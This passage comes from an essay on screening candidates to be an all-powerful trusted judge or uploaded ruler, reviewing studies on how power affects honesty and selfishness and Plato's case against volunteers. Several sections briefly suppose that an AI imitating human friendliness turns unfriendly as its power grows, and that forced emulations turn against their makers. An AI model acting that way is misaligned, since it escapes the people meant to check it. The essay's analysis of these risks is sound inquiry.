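If power changes people, even a perfect measurement of c can become inaccurate once they have it. Suppose Maria's conscience is worth 9 and Samuel's is worth 7, the temptation is worth 6, and nobody will punish them. Both would behave well if power didn't change them. If power lowers everyone's conscience by 2, Maria still behaves well and Samuel doesn't, so the selectors were right to prefer her. But if power lowers Maria's by 5 and leaves Samuel's unchanged, she misbehaves and he doesn't, so the selectors chose the wrong person. Selectors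 would then need to know how susceptible each candidate is to power, as well as how good they are now.

The third explanation affects the base rate among volunteers but not how good the tests are, and studies of who seeks power address it separately. All three explanations could be true. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a research review, suggests that power can profoundly change people but also frees them to express themselves, so differences between individuals may decide whether the results are good or bad. To find out whether a test can detect those differences, researchers have to measure a trait first and hand out power afterwards, preferably at random so that ambition can't explain the result.

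### Thinking about power

Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*, divided people by how they approach relationships. People with a communal orientation help others because those others need it, while people with an exchange orientation expect something comparable in return. The researchers then primed participants with the idea of power, bringing it to mind without drawing attention to it. They used words connected with power in the first study, and in the other two they seated some participants in a professor's chair and others in the visitor's chair across the desk.

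One study's measures included the length of the exercises participants chose for themselves when someone else would have to do the rest. When reminded of power, communal people acted in socially responsible ways, while exchange-oriented people acted more in their own interest. If the result is right, selectors could use a questionnaire about relationships to predict whether power will make a candidate act more responsibly or more selfishly.

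DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, tested a similar idea with moral identity, which is how much being caring, fair, generous and so on matters to someone's sense of self. In the experiment, as described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, some of the 102 undergraduates wrote about a time they had felt powerful, and others wrote about an ordinary day. The researchers then told the students that they each shared a pool of 500 points with other people and could take up to ten. Each point improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if people took too many, the pool would run out and nobody would win.

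Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among students who had written about power, those with a weak moral identity took 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. The questionnaire therefore predicted how much students took only when they had been thinking about power, which is more or less what selectors want from a test. Smithsonian Magazine concludes that power heightens the ethical tendencies people already have, and credits Abraham Lincoln with saying that the way to test a man's character is to give him power.

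A companion survey of 173 working adults found a similar pattern. Among people with a weak moral identity, assertive people were more likely than passive ones to say they had cheated their employer in the past week. Among people with a strong moral identity, assertive people were less likely to say so. However, nobody gave these adults power, and assertiveness may be associated with many other things.

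*Out of Control!?* reports a laboratory experiment and a field study in which moral identity affected how helpful powerful people were when their self-control had been worn down. This pattern did not appear among people with little power. A judge who never rests might therefore rely on her moral identity more than most people do. But the idea that self-control runs down with use has done badly in later tests, including a 2016 attempt by 23 laboratories to reproduce the effect, which found almost nothing.

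Even if moral identity works as DeCelles and colleagues say, a candidate can fake the score as easily as any other self-report. Daniel, the sincere zealot, would score high without faking. He would probably leave more points in the shared pool after thinking about power, and still use real power to force everyone into his church.

### How far to trust the priming studies

Many psychologists have given people "power" by asking them to remember or imagine it. Bendahan and colleagues object that remembering power is not the same as having it when you make a decision. They also point out that such experiments are prone to demand effects, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to see and act accordingly. Students who have just written an essay about being in charge may well guess what the study is testing.

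Some well-known results of this kind have not been replicated. One was that recalling power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. Many Labs 3, a 2016 project that repeated ten psychological experiments with students from twenty participant pools, found almost no effect. Another was that standing in an expansive "power pose" changes people's hormone levels and makes them take more risks. The original experiment had 42 participants. In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated it with 200 and found that the pose made people feel more powerful but changed neither their hormone levels nor their behaviour.

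There is also a problem with what the experiments compare. In a 2018 review that included several meta-analyses, Michael Schaerer and colleagues noted that many studies set powerful people against powerless ones and have no neutral group. The usual conclusion is that power did something to the first group, when powerlessness may have done something to the second. They found that the effects of low power were at least as strong as those of high power. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* reports one such effect, namely that people with less power tell more lies to promote themselves. (Candidates for the role don't have power yet, so this is a reason to check what they say about themselves.)

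DeCelles and colleagues did have a neutral group, so this last criticism doesn't apply to them, but their sample size is more worrying. If about 50 students wrote each essay, the experiment could reliably detect an effect only if the correlation between moral identity and points taken differed by nearly 0.6 between the two groups. Few effects in psychology are that large, and small studies that find one have often overestimated it. Selectors should treat the result as promising but tentative.

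### Leaders with real money

Bendahan and colleagues gave participants actual power, although only over money. In the first of two experiments, they randomly chose 162 of 478 business students in Switzerland to be leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision, and the followers, who sat in the same room, had no say.

By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. A leader with one follower could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60. The researchers then increased power in two ways. Some leaders had three followers, who shared the loss of 60. Some could also gain 150 points while their followers lost a total of 180. Whenever a leader chose selfishly, the followers' total loss was a little larger than the leader's gain.

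With one follower and no extra option, 39% of leaders chose selfishly. The figure was 61% with three followers, 59% with the extra option, and 78% with both.

The second experiment is more useful to selectors, because the researchers measured the leaders' traits several weeks beforehand and then watched them over fifteen rounds. Before play began, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader would do and announced the results. About 81% chose the default division, 16% the generous one and 3% the selfish one. All 168 leaders played the first five rounds with one follower and three options. A random 72 then got two more followers for the next five rounds, and kept them for the last five, when they could also choose the very selfish option. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

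The table gives the chance that a leader chose selfishly in every round of a stage, or in none, according to the researchers' statistical model.

| Leaders | Selfish choices | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 | Rounds 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given more power | All five rounds | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| Given more power | None | 40% | 34% | 22% |
| Power unchanged | All five rounds | 14% | 13% | 15% |
| Power unchanged | None | 50% | 51% | 49% |

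The leaders' stated principles did little to restrain them. Among those who had said that a responsible leader would not choose selfishly, 47% of the low-power group and 19% of the high-power group (13 of 67) kept to this throughout the last ten rounds.

### Whether honesty protected them

The researchers measured honesty with the HEXACO questionnaire, which includes a statement about never accepting a bribe that Samuel would sincerely endorse. They expected honest leaders to resist the effect of power. Leaders who scored one standard deviation higher on honesty started about a third of a standard deviation lower on selfish behaviour, so the questionnaire predicted initial behaviour about as well as a respectable hiring test predicts job performance. But honesty had no significant influence on how much worse leaders became when they got more power.

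In terms of Maria and Samuel, the questionnaire measured something about c but did not predict who would lose more of it. It could still be useful, because if everyone gets worse at about the same rate, someone who starts lower may finish lower too. Honesty may also give modest protection, since the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. With groups of 72 and 96, it would reliably have detected a difference only if honesty's correlation with growing selfishness was about 0.4 stronger in one group than in the other.

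A second calculation estimates how much selectors can learn from a trial with little power. Suppose that extra power never makes anyone behave better. Then every leader who stayed clean with more power, meaning they never chose selfishly in ten rounds, would also have stayed clean with less. It follows that about 41% of those who stay clean with less power would also stay clean with more (19 divided by 47). So if selectors ran a perfect trial at low power and kept only people with spotless conduct, nearly six in ten of them would still choose selfishly at least once when their power increased, compared with about eight in ten without a trial. The true figures may be a little better, since the high-power group was somewhat more selfish from the start. The standard is also severe. If selectors only ask that a leader choose selfishly less than half the time, the trial cuts the failure rate from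 52% to about 40%.

It is harder to tell whether power changed these leaders or revealed them. Their behaviour worsened most in the last five rounds, when a single choice could earn them three times as much as before. A person whose character had stayed the same might take 150 points after refusing 50. As Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge, adding followers also made selfishness easier to excuse, because each of three followers lost 20 points, whereas a single follower had lost 60. A fourth stage could settle the question by returning the leaders to one follower and three options. Staying selfish would mean that power had changed them, while going back to their old habits would mean that it had only revealed what they would do for a larger prize.

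### Testing for susceptibility

Testosterone was the one trait that did predict which leaders got worse, so it would interest selectors who want a test of susceptibility. Power made leaders more selfish whether their testosterone was high (one standard deviation above the mean) or low (one below), but the increase was more than twice as large in those with high testosterone. The researchers measured testosterone from saliva, so leaders couldn't fake the result by choosing the right answers, as they could on a questionnaire.

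Mead and colleagues (2018) studied whether power increases narcissism, and expected people with high testosterone to be more susceptible. According to PsyPost, they told some participants that they would be the "boss" in a group task and others that everyone would have equal control. Among people with high testosterone, those told they would be the boss were more likely to agree that they insist on getting the respect due to them, or that there is nothing wrong with occasionally taking credit for a subordinate's idea. The rest of the sample, about 85%, did not become more narcissistic.

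If this is right, it is a problem for personality screening. Narcissism had the strongest link with misconduct of the three dark triad traits, and here it rose because of the appointment. A candidate could get an accurate low score before taking office and become more narcissistic soon afterwards.

Rejecting everyone with high testosterone would not be an adequate screen, however. Men have several times as much of it as women, so a simple cutoff would exclude mostly men, including many who would have behaved well. The evidence also comes from only two experiments with mild kinds of power, and findings that one trait matters only in combination with another often fail to replicate. Bendahan and colleagues also found that conscientious leaders became more selfish over the rounds, as did extraverts, which would surprise employers who hire for conscientiousness. The researchers are reluctant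 to interpret this result because it is an average over both groups.

### Judging presidents after the fact

In a 2012 observational study, Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues used personality ratings of 42 US presidents, up to George W. Bush, by more than a hundred biographers and other specialists. The raters had to describe each president as he was before he took office. Presidents who rated higher on the bold, socially confident side of psychopathy tended to get better marks from historians for leadership and for handling crises. Those who rated higher on the impulsive and antisocial side were more likely to tolerate unethical behaviour by subordinates and to face attempts in Congress to impeach them.

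The following year Ashley Watts and colleagues reported that presidents higher in grandiose narcissism were rated better for overall greatness but also had more trouble over ethics. If so, selectors who exclude narcissists from a powerful post might lose some effective leaders along with the unethical ones. That loss seems acceptable when choosing a trusted judge, who doesn't have to win elections or get bills through Congress.

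But this is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted how the presidents would behave, because the experts knew how each presidency turned out. Someone rating the Richard Nixon of 1968 already knows about Watergate and can't ignore it, even if asked to. This alone could produce a correlation between "earlier" traits and later conduct, even if voters in 1968 had no way to predict that conduct. A fairer study would give raters anonymised letters and speeches from before each man's presidency, though many experts would recognise who wrote them.

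The sample of 42 presidents is also small, so an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0 and 0.55. Presidents also face courts, newspapers, a hostile party and the next election, so s stays large. Their record can show at most which traits get people into trouble in a system designed to catch them.

### From three dollars to everything

In the last rounds of Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, a leader who made the most selfish choice gained $3 and cost each of three strangers $1.20. The leaders were students of about 21, and the experiment lasted a single session. Selectors who use these results to predict how someone would act with power over everyone have to extrapolate beyond the evidence, and it isn't obvious in which direction they would err.

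The experiments may make people look worse than they are. The rules allowed every choice, nobody suffered much, and some students may have treated it as a game to win. Someone who takes $1.20 from a stranger this way wouldn't necessarily take the stranger's house. Higher stakes raise g, but they also raise c, because most people feel far worse about serious harm, and nobody knows which rises faster when the stakes go from three dollars to the whole future.

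Such experiments may also make people look better than they are. Over fifteen decisions, a leader has no time to attract flatterers, or to get used to obedience and see it as his due. The leaders also knew they would be ordinary students again later that day, which gave them a reason to remember what it is like to be a follower. A ruler who expects to stay in office forever has no such reason.

All these games also tested the same temptation, greed. A judge with power over everything already has whatever money can buy, so she might pass every test of greed just because another $3 is worth nothing to her. She would be tempted instead to improve people against their will, or to put off handing over power until things were in better order. Omar, the regent, could play all fifteen rounds generously and still delay handing power to the king.

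Power might also affect how an entirely unselfish judge reasons. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes the claim that power corrupts as too simple, because power can make moral behaviour better or worse. Some theories predict that powerful people facing a dilemma will care more about rules, since rules protect their position, while others predict that they will think more abstractly and so pay more attention to outcomes than to rules. A judge chosen partly for her views on when it is right to harm one person to save five might hold different views after a month in the role, without having become less honest.

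### A narrow range of tests

Wei Dai also has an argument more general than his doubts about uploading philosophers. It starts from the known problem that an AI system that behaves well in its training conditions may behave badly in unfamiliar ones, which engineers call distributional shift. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and becomes dangerous in an office.

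Dai thinks people have the same weakness. He suggests thinking of a human as "a really badly designed AI with a convoluted architecture that nobody understands", which doesn't know what it ultimately wants. We call humans safe because they have passed certain tests, but the tests covered a very narrow range of situations. He suspects that people behave sensibly only in a small range of possible circumstances and badly in many others, rather than just having a few blind spots.

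A long record of honesty doesn't show how someone will act once he has power. Suppose Samuel has been honest on each of 7,500 working days when payments needed two extra signatures. A standard rule of thumb (divide 3 by the number of trials) lets us be 95% confident that his chance of stealing on a similar day is below 1 in 2,500. But a day when he controls the money alone isn't similar, so the rule puts no limit on his chance of stealing then, and more days with the extra signatures wouldn't change that. Every screening method has this problem, because selectors can only test candidates in situations that the selectors can arrange.

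One of Dai's examples concerns judgement more than character. Suppose you are playing a game on a very powerful computer, and the game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be conscious. May you switch it off? Does it matter if you save the game first but never intend to resume it, or if another copy is running elsewhere? Most kind people have no reliable instinct about this because they have never faced anything like it. A trusted judge would face many such questions, and Maria's years at the hospice would give her only limited help in answering them.

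One possible reply is that instincts keep people safe. If someone's grand theory implies that he should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, a gut feeling that this is monstrous may stop him. Dai agrees that instinct and reasoning can check each other. But sometimes both go wrong together, especially when a person badly wants a conclusion, and sometimes a person is so confident in one that he ignores the other. In the game, instinct is no use as a check.

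A better reply is that human reasoning has already coped with enormous changes. Nobody evolved to run a city of ten million people or to set interest rates, yet people do both tolerably well, which is a good reason to think Dai's safe region is larger than he fears. However, people learned to run cities over thousands of years and made terrible mistakes, and others could usually notice the mistakes and remove whoever made them. A single ruler running at a thousand times human speed would have to get much of it right the first time.

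Selectors could act on Dai's point by keeping the judge as close as possible to conditions in which they have seen her do well. They could ask her ordinary questions, one at a time, and let her go home in the evening. That would suit an adviser but be impossible for a ruler, because a ruler's circumstances are unfamiliar from the moment she takes over.

### Friendliness among equals

Gaining power may be particularly dangerous if, as a commenter quoted on Issawiki proposes, human friendliness is largely a means of cooperating with people of similar power and often breaks down when someone acquires a lot more. An AI that faithfully imitated a typical friendly human would then become unfriendly as it grew powerful, even if nobody manipulated it and it never altered itself. The same would apply to an upload.

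Suppose two neighbours do each other favours worth £50 a month, and one of them has the chance to steal the other's tools, which are worth £300. The theft would end the favours, so after seven months the thief would be worse off. A selfish man with a little patience leaves the tools alone, and nobody can distinguish him from a real friend. If he becomes his neighbour's absolute ruler, he can take the tools and still command the favours, so he no longer gains anything by being kind, even though his preferences haven't changed.

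This is a version of the claim that power reveals people's character, with the unpleasant addition that the character it reveals is typical. If this were true of everyone, screening could not help because there would be no suitable person to find.

Some people seem to stay kind even when they have nothing to gain from it. In Bendahan and colleagues' games, the followers could not retaliate and did not know who their leader was, so leaders could not benefit from being kind. Yet in the first experiment, 61% of the leaders with the least power refused to take extra. Some may have acted from habit, or suspected that the researchers could identify them. But the low-power leaders in the second experiment had fifteen rounds to learn that selfishness had no consequences, and they were no more selfish at the end than at the beginning. One session is a short time to lose a habit, so this result is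 evidence only against the view that kindness vanishes as soon as it stops being useful.

The argument also infers too quickly what friendly people want from why friendliness evolved. Parents may have evolved to love their children because it helped spread their genes, but that doesn't mean they are thinking about genes, and many people love an adopted child just as much. Kindness may likewise have evolved because it helped people cooperate, and many people may now want it for its own sake. How much of it would survive absolute power is still an open question, and the fall from 61% to 22% in the same experiment, when leaders had more followers and a larger prize, isn't reassuring.

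### People who stayed decent

The best counterargument is that some people stay decent in office, and selectors need only one such person. Thirteen of the 67 high-power leaders kept to their principles in all of the last ten rounds, though nothing prevented them from doing otherwise. Allowing for the size of the sample, this suggests that between 12% and 30% of such students would do the same.

Screeners still need to identify which candidate would resist the extra power. Honesty scores, the obvious measure, did not predict this. Many of the officials who come to mind as examples of decency had to answer to somebody, so we can't tell how much of their good behaviour was due to character and how much to supervision.

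Rulers with almost nobody above them provide a harder test. Between AD 98 and 180, Rome had four emperors in a row whom later generations admired: Trajan, Hadrian, Antoninus Pius and Marcus Aurelius. None was the son of the previous emperor, who had instead adopted a grown man or a promising youth as his heir (though some ancient writers doubted that Trajan really chose Hadrian). These adoptions are about the closest thing in history to screening someone for nearly absolute power, and all four appear to have worked.

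There are reasons to discount this run of four good emperors as evidence for screening. If half of all plausible candidates would have ruled as well, luck would produce four in a row one time in sixteen, and historians noticed this run because it was unusual. The writers who praised these men mostly cared about how emperors treated senators. Even by that standard Hadrian is a doubtful case, since four leading senators were put to death near the start of his reign. All four emperors kept slaves, and Trajan fought a brutal war of conquest in Dacia. They also were not entirely safe from punishment, since conspirators had murdered the emperor Domitian two years before Trajan came to power.

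The selectors probably benefited from first watching their candidates use a good deal of power. Trajan had commanded armies and governed a province. Marcus spent 23 years as heir, much of it helping Antoninus to govern. Such a trial can't expose a patient deceiver or show how the final increase in power will affect an honest man, but that increase was smaller for Marcus than it would be for a hospice manager or a philosopher.

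Marcus Aurelius seems to have handled power well. He ruled conscientiously for nineteen years and wrote private notes reminding himself not to become a tyrant. But he abandoned the practice of adopting an heir, which had brought him to power, and made his own son, Commodus, co-emperor at fifteen. Commodus became one of Rome's worst emperors.

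## Whether wanting the role should disqualify a candidate

Marcus Aurelius did not ask to become emperor. According to an ancient biography, which is not always reliable, he was dismayed as a teenager to learn that Hadrian had arranged for him to join the imperial family, and he moved into Hadrian's house reluctantly. It adds that he often quoted Plato's view that cities do well when philosophers rule them. Plato also thought the best rulers would rather be doing something else. If he was right, selectors could learn something useful about candidates from who applies.

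### Plato's argument

In Plato's *Republic* (347), Socrates argues that good people will govern only to avoid a penalty, and that the worst penalty is to be governed by someone worse than themselves. A good ruler works for the people he rules, so he needs some reward for doing it, and good people don't care enough about money or honour to govern for either. In a city of good people, Socrates says, the citizens would compete to avoid office as eagerly as they now compete to hold it.

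Socrates comes back to the subject at 520–521, after describing prisoners in a cave who mistake shadows for real things. He compares philosophers to prisoners who have climbed out into the sunlight, and says the city has to make them go back down and govern. They would rather stay outside, which he considers an advantage, because a city is best governed when its rulers are least eager to rule. If people go into politics to get the good things their own lives lack, they fight over office, and the fighting ruins both them and the city.

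Applied to a trusted judge, the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. The role is worth more to people who would abuse it than to people who would use it well.
2. The more a role is worth to someone, the more likely they are to seek it.
3. So dangerous people are more common among those who seek the role than among those who don't.
4. No available test can remove all of this extra danger.
5. So selectors should reject anyone who seeks the role.

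The earlier steps don't fully support the last one. Even if volunteers are more dangerous on average, selectors should reject them all only if the extra danger outweighs what they would lose by turning willing people away.

Economists call the problem in step 3 adverse selection, which means an offer tends to attract the riskiest takers. If a company sells health insurance to everyone at the same price, the people who expect to fall ill are the keenest to buy. But insurers can't solve the problem by refusing everyone who wants insurance, since they would have no customers. Instead, they often cover a firm's whole workforce, so healthy people join too. Selectors could do something similar by approaching people who haven't applied.

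### What volunteering does to the odds

Suppose that 1% of people are dangerous, and that 30% of them would volunteer for the role, compared with 5% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 people, 30 dangerous ones and 495 harmless ones would volunteer, so 5.7% of the volunteers would be dangerous. If the volunteers then took the test described earlier, which catches 80% of dangerous people and wrongly rejects 10% of the rest, six dangerous volunteers and about 446 harmless ones would pass. About 1.3% of those who passed would be dangerous, which is slightly worse than the 1% risk of picking someone at random from the whole population without a test.

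Volunteering multiplies the odds that someone is dangerous by 6 (30/5), and passing the test divides them by 4.5, so the test does not quite undo the effect of advertising the role.

| Group | Dangerous before the test | Dangerous among those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| Everyone | 1.0% | 0.22% |
| People who didn't volunteer | 0.7% | 0.17% |

Volunteering is much stronger evidence of danger than not volunteering is of safety. Seventy of the 100 dangerous people didn't volunteer, perhaps because they were busy or had never heard of the role. Selectors would gain a lot by not relying on volunteers, but little more by insisting on someone who didn't want the job.

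These results depend heavily on the invented ratio of 6. If dangerous people volunteered only twice as often as others (10% against 5%), about 2% of volunteers would be dangerous before the test and 0.4% after it. Nobody has measured the real ratio, because nobody has advertised this role. The available studies concern ordinary government jobs, success at work and attitudes to uploading.

### Who approves of uploading

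Several writers on AI safety have worried that callous people would be especially keen to be uploaded first. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, looked for signs of this in an online survey of 1,007 English-speaking adults. Participants filled in the Short Dark Triad, the 27-statement questionnaire, and judged twelve dilemmas, mostly about killing or injuring one person to save several others. They then read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots that replace his neurons one by one and copy his brain to a computer. His body falls to the ground, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated nine statements about what he had done, such as "The scientist should be punished for what he did."

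Approval had a correlation of 0.18 with Machiavellianism, 0.15 with psychopathy and about zero with narcissism. Before collecting data, the researchers had publicly registered a prediction that psychopathy would be linked to approval even after allowing for people's answers to the dilemmas and for how easily sexual matters disgusted them. Their original model showed this link, but it was weak and stopped being significant when they removed an unrelated part of the model that hadn't worked. When they then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, they found a stronger link, which survived various changes to the model.

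The researchers say this second analysis was exploratory, because they chose it after the first gave disappointing results. They suggest that psychopaths are too impulsive to care about a technology that might bring power only in the long run, whereas Machiavellians plan ahead. This explanation is plausible and fits the worry about patient deceivers, but psychologists could probably have found a plausible explanation if the result had been for narcissism instead. Someone should therefore repeat the test on new people before selectors rely on it.

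The correlation is also small, at 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in approval. Approval was more strongly correlated with sexual disgust (−0.32), such as discomfort at overhearing strangers having sex, and with willingness to sacrifice one person for several (0.26). Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people willing to make that sacrifice may see death as needless suffering or waste, which would be a kind reason to approve. They also suggest that some Machiavellians may use such arguments to hide their motives.

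Suppose that the 5% of people who approve most strongly are exactly the people who would volunteer. If approval and Machiavellianism both follow bell curves, the correlation implies that about 12% of the most Machiavellian 1% would volunteer, compared with 4.9% of everyone else, a ratio of about 2.4. A ratio of 6 would require a correlation of about 0.43.

But people can approve of uploading without wanting to be uploaded themselves. The scientist in the story also gained no power over anybody, and power is presumably what would interest a Machiavellian most. Selectors therefore can't use the study to estimate how many dangerous people would volunteer, and the true ratio could be higher or lower than 2.4.

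Many volunteers might simply want to stay alive. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier evidence that people who fear death approve of uploading more. Its own survey found the least approval among people who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their existence mattered. Someone who volunteered out of fear of death might still be kind, but if few of the volunteers were religious, many people would feel that the group didn't represent them, which is the problem Wei Dai raised about philosophers. Selectors could remove this motive by offering to upload people without giving them the role, then seeing who still wanted the role.

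### Who wants to work for the government

Researchers have better evidence about who wants ordinary public office. Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, studied 669 final-year students in Bangalore. Each student privately rolled a die 42 times and reported the results, earning more money for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but about a third reported totals that an honest person would reach roughly 1% of the time. Students whose totals were above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job. Students also chose how much of a sum of money to keep and how much to give to charity, and those who kept one standard deviation more were about 4 percentage points more likely to want a government job.

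Hanna and Wang checked whether the dice game predicted real misconduct by giving it to 165 government nurses, whom they paid in sweets. Inspectors had recorded the nurses' attendance on surprise visits over about two years. Nurses with totals above the median were about 7 percentage points more likely to be missing when they should have been at work. Their answers to direct questions about bribery and getting ahead did not predict their attendance, perhaps because people can easily see which answers look good. (A candidate for trusted judge would probably see through the dice game as well.)

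In Denmark, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite pattern among 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen. Each student silently guessed the result of a die roll 40 times, saw the result each time, and then reported the guess. A correct guess earned money. Since an honest student should be right about one time in six, the researchers could estimate how often each student cheated:

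cheating rate = 6/5 × (share of guesses reported as correct − 1/6)

A student who claimed to be right 20 times out of 40 would have an estimated cheating rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the rest.

Money explains part of the difference. Students who cared a lot about wages cheated more, and Danish government jobs pay new graduates about 5,000 kroner ($830) a month less than private ones. Barfort and colleagues asked the students which they would choose under various hypothetical pay gaps. If private jobs paid 20,000 kroner more, students who would still choose the government had cheated 31% of the time, compared with 43% for the others. If the government paid at least 10,000 kroner more than private employers, those who chose it were less honest than those who didn't.

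The first premise of the argument isn't true of every job. About 53% of the Danish students who practically never cheated wanted to work in public administration, compared with roughly 35% of those who cheated at least half the time. Wanting the job was a mildly good sign among these students, though it was a mildly bad one in India. The two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to show exactly why, but pay and opportunities for corruption are obvious candidates.

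Selectors can control some of what attracts the wrong people. An adviser's post with a modest salary, published answers and a fixed term would probably attract fewer crooks than one with lavish perks. The literature review in *The Dark Triad traits in the South African workplace* describes Machiavellians as preferring jobs with a lot of autonomy and little strict oversight, so supervision might deter some of them from applying and catch others later. But selectors can't make the role of sole ruler unattractive by cutting the salary, since a ruler can set his own. Both dice games also measured petty cheating for money, and Daniel, the sincere zealot, would report every roll truthfully but might still be very keen to rule.

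### Who gets power

Dangerous people may want power more than others without being any better at getting it. In *People with disagreeable personalities*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) measured students' personalities and asked about their careers roughly 14 years later. In two studies, with 457 and 214 people, selfish and quarrelsome students had reached about the same level of power as the rest. An extra standard deviation of disagreeableness went with only 0.05 standard deviations more power in one study and 0.02 in the other, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The corresponding figures for extraversion were 0.25 and 0.24.

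Anderson and colleagues attribute the result to two effects that cancel out. Disagreeable people intimidate others, which helps them rise, but they are also less generous, which makes colleagues less willing to support them. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings don't directly show what happens in electoral politics, though disagreeable politicians may also have trouble keeping allies. The science writer Emily Reynolds adds that such people might do better in industries that don't value kindness.

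The study measured who had power, not who had wanted it, so it neither supports nor refutes Plato. It does suggest that colleagues often provide a check that a selection panel would not. A bully who needs forty people to cooperate with him for fourteen years has to be tolerable to them, but he only has to impress a panel for an afternoon. If the panel then uploads him, he can work with copies of himself, so being unpopular with colleagues no longer holds him back.

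### Wanting the outcome, the work or the power

A candidate may want the role for different reasons. She may want the outcome, such as a world without cruelty, and be just as happy if somebody else achieved it. She may want the work, because she finds moral questions absorbing. Or she may want the power, and enjoy the thought of others having to obey her. Plato's complaint about people who love ruling applies mainly to the desire for power, but a rule against wanting the role treats all three motives alike.

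Even the safer motives can lead to trouble. Daniel wants only the outcome, so he would gladly give the role to another believer, but everyone would still end up in his church. Omar, the regent who keeps postponing the king's accession, can always find one more reform to finish, partly because he loves the work. So selectors still have to ask what outcome a candidate wants and whether she could stop.

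The selectors could try to separate the motives by making candidates real offers. They could tell Helen, the philosopher, that they have found someone just as able, and ask her to spend a year training that person. If she wants the outcome, she should be pleased, but she would probably find a respectable argument that she has to be the one chosen. They could also offer her an unpaid, anonymous post as an adviser, on condition that she gives up any chance of a more powerful one. Someone who wants the work might accept happily. Without that condition, a schemer would take the post as a first step, since modest posts of this kind tend to gain power.

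### Altruists want it too

If the role matters enormously, kind people have strong reasons to want it. Suppose Maria, the hospice manager, learns that the only other candidate enjoys hurting people. She ought to want the job, and the selectors would be absurd to hold this against her. Plato's good citizens similarly take office to avoid being ruled by someone worse. Plato objects to people who want to rule for the sake of ruling, and he needs a few others who will rule when the alternative is bad enough.

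A rule against volunteers could therefore remove many of the best candidates. Suppose that 900 of the 9,900 harmless people in the earlier example are exceptional altruists, and that 30% of them volunteer, compared with only 2.5% of the other harmless people. The total number of volunteers is the same as before. Choosing from non-volunteers instead of volunteers would cut the share of dangerous people from 5.7% to 0.7%, but it would also cut the share of exceptional altruists from 51% to 7%.

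Whether excluding volunteers is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous judge could do. The estimates here assume that an ordinary decent judge is worth half as much as an altruistic one. If the selectors choose at random and have no test, excluding volunteers is worthwhile only if a dangerous judge would do more than about 4 times as much harm as an altruist would do good. If they test everyone first, the threshold rises to about 20 times, because the test removes most of the dangerous volunteers.

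The more power a role carries, the more suspicious selectors should be of someone who wants it. A permanent ruler could do great harm, as in the hypothetical lottery where Hell was 100 times as bad as Heaven was good. An adviser whom people can ignore might well do far less harm, so selectors could reasonably consider volunteers for that post.

### Pretended reluctance

A rule against wanting the role would give every ambitious candidate a reason to pretend not to want it, and dishonest people would find this easiest. In Shakespeare's *Richard III*, Richard has several people killed to get the crown. When the Lord Mayor and citizens come to offer it to him, he appears between two clergymen with a prayer book, says he is unfit to rule, and accepts only after they persuade him.

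Suppose everyone learns of the rule, and 80% of the dangerous people who want the role now hide their ambition, but only 20% of the harmless ones do. Six dangerous people and 396 harmless ones volunteer openly, so just 1.5% of the open volunteers are dangerous, compared with 1.0% of everyone else. The rule has therefore removed most of the evidence it relied on. Of the people hiding their ambition, 24 are dangerous and 99 are harmless, so about one in five is dangerous.

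The risk from candidates who hide their ambition depends on how the selectors find people. If they draft someone by lot from 10,000 people, a pretender has no better chance than anybody else. If they ask for nominations, he can get friends to nominate him and then pretend to accept reluctantly. Selectors shouldn't give extra credit for reluctance, because that would make them especially easy for him to fool. They could still look for signs of ambition that are hard to hide, such as years spent cultivating the people who make the appointment.

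### A judge who consents

Selectors who want to behave decently need the candidate's consent. The procedure in Laakasuo and colleagues' story leaves the scientist's body limp on the floor, and a real one might also destroy the brain it copied. Socrates is willing to compel his philosophers to rule. When his companion Glaucon objects that this would wrong them by giving them a worse life, Socrates replies that the law aims at the good of the whole city and that they owe the city for their education. Few people would accept this as a reason for scanning someone's brain against their will.

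Forcing someone into the role would also be unwise. If a person who hates the work is copied a thousand times, the result is a thousand people who hate it and have good reason to escape. Wyeth similarly argues in an essay on uploading that an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might well turn against its original.

Selectors can meet this objection by distinguishing people who seek the role from those willing to take it when asked. But the people who accept are not a random sample either. Suppose the selectors ask all 10,000 people, and 90% of the dangerous ones accept but only 30% of the harmless ones do. Then 2.9% of those who accept are dangerous, which is lower than 5.7% but still nearly three times the base rate. If 80% of the harmless people accepted, the figure would be 1.1%.

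The selectors should make the role easy to accept for people with little desire for power. They could offer a short term, the right to resign and a method of scanning that leaves the original person unharmed. Ruth, the magistrate who became suspicious of her neighbours during a winter alone, might agree to six months with visitors even if she would refuse a century by herself. These terms would be harder to offer a sole ruler, whose job would last forever. Ordinary people have good reasons to refuse such a job.

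### An open volunteer

Cole Wyeth, the AI theorist who proposed emulating many people, says in the discussion of his essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) that the goal is to become one of the early emulations and help shape the new society's culture, regulations and technology into something good and stable. He can't be sure of a place, but he would fight for one. A strict rule against wanting the role would disqualify him.

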